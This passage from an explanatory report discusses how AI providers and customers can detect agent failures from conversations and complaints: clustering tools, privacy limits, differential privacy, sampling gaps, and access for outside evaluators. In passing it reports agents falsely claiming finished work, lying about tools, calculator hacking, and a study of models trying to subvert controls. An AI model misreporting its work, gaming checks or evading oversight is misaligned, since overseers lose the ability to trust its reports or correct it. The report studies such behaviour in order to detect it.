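5. **Audit.** A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

If the airline's provider asked what users had objected to, one group might be titled "Report a missing bag after a flight change", and an engineer could learn of the fault from that title alone.

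Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations, and it sorted them by subject with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. But finding the subject of a conversation is easier than judging whether the model behaved badly or the user was frustrated. Anthropic warns researchers not to cite the 2024 paper's accuracy figures in support of such judgements, because the paper did not validate them.

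Anthropic also warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will always find one. For example, it may label a correct answer that lacks caveats as "overconfidence". Researchers should therefore let the model answer "nothing notable". They also shouldn't use group sizes to measure how common a fault is, because two runs on the same data produce different groups.

### What aggregation hides

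Minimum group sizes remove rare failures. Suppose a provider analyses 250,000 conversations and requires at least 50 to form a group. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would appear in 25, which is too few. Anthropic merges some small groups, so those 25 might end up in a larger one called "Get help with travel bookings", where nobody would notice them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious.

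Evaluations and churn rates both miss rare faults, so a provider that relied on them would still need detailed complaints. Aggregate reports are designed to leave out that detail.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for people abusing its services, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit. It can trace the results to individual accounts, but only a few authorised staff can see them. A provider could investigate severe agent failures the same way, using strict limits on access to protect users.

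Minimum sizes also protect privacy less than they seem to. If a report on 100 conversations lists frustration as "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29%, anyone can work out that the user was highly frustrated in the remaining one. Before publishing data from its outside studies, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

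Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) nevertheless extracted private medical facts from artificial chats that they ran through their own copy of Clio. They argue that the Imperial audit assumed too weak an attacker, while Anthropic considers an attack like theirs possible but impractical. Because of the audit, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will hide more of the rare failures.

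### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy replaces judgements about attackers with a mathematical limit on what a published figure can reveal about one person. Let *D* be the real data and *D′* the same data without one person's records. A method *M* of producing the figure is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

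and the same is true with *D* and *D′* swapped. With ε = 0.1, for example, including a person can make any result at most about 1.1 times as probable.

A company can meet this condition for a count of users by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. If 10,000 travellers asked for a human last month, the airline might publish 10,014 or 9,986, and the error wouldn't matter.

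Suppose the agent sent three travellers' passport details to strangers. The published count could easily be 17 or −11. It would be zero or less 37% of the time, and with no leaks at all, it would be three or more 37% of the time. Whatever number the airline publishes, that number is at most *e*^0.3, or about 1.35, times as likely with three leaks as with none, so it is almost worthless as evidence of a leak.

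Raising ε to 1 would increase that limit to about 20, but one person's presence could then make a result 2.7 times as likely. Repeated publication also weakens the protection. If the airline published a count every week with ε = 0.1, the total ε for someone who might appear in every count could reach 5.2 in a year.

Clio doesn't use differential privacy, because Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply to written descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues mention a similar system, Urania, that offers formal privacy guarantees. But if differential privacy adds enough noise to hide whether three particular people were affected, the results can't reliably show that three people were affected.

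### Missing conversations

The conversations a provider can analyse aren't a random sample. When OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations, it used only those of users who allow it to improve its models with their data. Field reports in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that Anthropic has a similar policy, which covers chats and coding sessions unless the user opts out. Anthropic extended its retention period to five years for users who don't opt out.

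Opt-outs can distort a measured failure rate if users who opt out use the agent differently from those who don't. Suppose 30% of users opt out because they handle confidential work, and the agent fails in 6% of their sessions but in 2% of everyone else's. If users in both groups average the same number of sessions, the true rate is 3.2%, but the provider will measure 2% because it sees only the sessions of users who didn't opt out.

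Business contracts leave a larger gap. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their published results. Anthropic leaves some accounts with "zero retention" agreements out of even its safety investigations. Its 2026 studies with outside researchers also excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. A company that builds a customer-service agent on Claude would normally use the API, so these studies reveal little about agents like the airline's.

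Some signals of failure appear only after the relevant logs have been deleted. For example, if a provider deletes its logs after 30 days and a customer declines to renew after a year, sessions that might explain the decision will be gone. The provider could keep a short record of each session, including the agent's version, the tools it used and whether the task succeeded. This record would contain far less personal information than the conversation, but it would also give engineers less evidence if they later suspected a new kind of fault. Retention terms differ between plans and change over time, so a provider comparing data from two years should check that it was allowed to keep the same kinds of sessions in both.

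### When two companies hold half the evidence each

Even complete logs may not show whether the agent succeeded. In the lost-bag case, the provider's log might end with the agent telling the traveller that the flight had been changed. The missing bag appears only in the airline's booking system, and the traveller's angry call is in its call records. But the airline may not know that the provider switched to a new model that morning.

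Under the GDPR, the airline is usually the "controller", which decides how and why to use the data, and the provider is usually a "processor", which acts on the airline's instructions. A provider that wants to use the chats to improve its product for other customers therefore needs the airline's agreement and a legal basis of its own.

The two companies can combine their evidence without exchanging names. They give each session a random case number, and the airline sends the provider a list of case numbers with their outcomes (bag kept, bag lost or traveller called again). The provider adds the model version used in each session and calculates each version's failure rate. The companies need to read conversations only if one version looks worse, and then only a sample. The contract should require shared case numbers from the start, because nobody can match sessions later without them.

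### When the users are employees

An employer that monitors an AI agent also monitors the people who use it. The same log that shows an agent failing in 30% of an accountant's tasks also shows when the accountant started work and how often they asked for help. Asking employees for consent doesn't solve this, because European data protection authorities generally doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

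Young, whose five stages of adoption appeared earlier, would measure teams and other groups but not individuals. Young argues that scoring each person would turn the method into surveillance, and that employees would lose the trust that makes them use the agent honestly. An employee who expects a manager to treat corrections as a sign of incompetence may stop correcting the agent in the log and fix its work elsewhere, which would make the agent seem to improve.

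Young suggests reporting a group's results only if it has at least 50 users and 60 days of data. Under that rule, a 12-person payroll team would never get its own figure, even if the agent failed at payroll every week. The employer also has to make sure that nobody can work out a small group's result by subtraction. If it published figures for a department of 62 people and for the 50 outside payroll, a manager could calculate the payroll team's result.

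For a small team, it would be better to let members report faults directly and attach the sessions they choose. Engineers could read those sessions with the names removed, and managers would see only the department's totals. This would miss some failures, since people won't report the ones they don't notice.

### Public conversations as a substitute

*We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Anka Reuel on AI companies' reports about how people use their products: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Customer organisations can check their own agents against their own records but can't see anyone else's records. Public incident records don't show how much people use each agent.

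OpenAI has tested whether outsiders could use public data to forecast how often its models misbehave in real use. It used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to let researchers publish the chats. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. It reports that forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from its own recent data.

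In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat, despite its age, reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning, but when Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the AI judge, the average error across the kinds of misalignment they tracked rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

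The method worked much worse for the misbehaviour that matters most in agents. For six kinds that Sheahan and Carroll consider closest to agents' work, including false claims of finished work and lies about tools, its errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so the model rarely had a long task to misreport. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, not from a dedicated agent such as Codex.

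Outsiders could use WildChat to check a provider's claims about common chatbot failures, but not its claims about customers leaving, because people trying a free research service in 2023 had different reasons to leave than customers paying for an agent today. Outsiders also know how accurate the method is only because OpenAI compared it with private data.

### Outside researchers and evaluators

In spring 2026 Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its users through Anthropic Insights. Each group wrote its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and advice on breaking its rules, but it couldn't block an unwelcome finding.

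Two early results are relevant to using complaints as evidence. The Stanford group found that friction between users and Claude was common but often productive, because it led people to clarify what they wanted. The Oxford group found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, though a refusal can be correct. Both studies used chatbot conversations.

The researchers never saw the conversations, so they couldn't check whether Claude had sorted them correctly. They could test their questions on WildChat first, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions for this reason. Anthropic found the project slow and expensive to run. It published the aggregate data, so others can repeat the analysis but not the sorting.

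Evaluators now working inside the companies may get closer to the raw records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes six researchers with company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain information, including customer data. That suggests they may come across such data, but it is unclear whether they are allowed to search usage records or complaints.

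METR's first assessment from inside Anthropic examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not customer complaints. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Readers of a similar report on customer complaints might have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the figures behind them.

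OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Work on monitoring could involve customers' conversations, but the tasks that two of the four have described don't focus on them:

- **Apollo Research:** Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months on whether models try to subvert controls during training, evaluations and use inside OpenAI.
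- **Transluce:** Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Transluce's review comes closest to addressing what tests miss. A natural extension would be to compare the evaluations with a sample of confirmed complaints. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot doesn't keep Altman's promise.

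### Figures that providers could publish

Outsiders could learn a lot without access to any conversations if providers published a few figures for each agent every quarter. A minimum set might look like this:

| Figure | Why outsiders need it |
|---|---|
| Number of users and tasks, in broad bands | To turn counts of failures into rates |
| Share of tasks completed, from a random sample checked against records | To include failures that users didn't notice |
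| Share of sessions abandoned, and share in which the user asked for a human | To compare reactions with the completion rate |
| Share of users who came back about the same problem within seven days | To find fixes that didn't hold |
| Share of new users and new accounts still active after 90 days | To measure departures |
| Number of confirmed faults, by how the provider found them | To see how often users revealed what tests had missed |
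| Share of sessions left out because of opt-outs or contracts | To judge how complete the other figures are |

The count of confirmed faults matters most for judging whether customer reactions find failures that tests miss. For example, a provider might report that tests found 25 of its 40 confirmed faults, staff found nine, complaints five and retention data one. That report would add more to the evidence than another survey of executives. The provider should also publish its definitions.

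Providers have commercial reasons to refuse outsiders access. Tamkin and colleagues point out that usage data can tell competitors about a company's customers. A provider that looks hard for faults will also report more of them than a careless rival, and buyers may wrongly conclude that its agent is worse. Publishing figures in broad ranges after a three-month delay would reduce what competitors learn. Misleading fault counts are harder to fix, though having outsiders check the random samples would at least make completion rates comparable for agents that do similar work.

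The privacy objection is strongest for small providers. If an agent has 12 airline customers and the next report shows 11, people in the industry may guess which one left. A small provider could combine several quarters or report only on individual users. It should also leave very small counts out of the public figures and give them to an evaluator or regulator in confidence. Adding enough noise to protect the people involved would make those counts useless.

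An evaluator inside the company could then recalculate the published figures from the original records and report whether they matched. The evaluator would need access to support tickets and session logs, and a contract allowing it to report a mismatch without the provider's permission.
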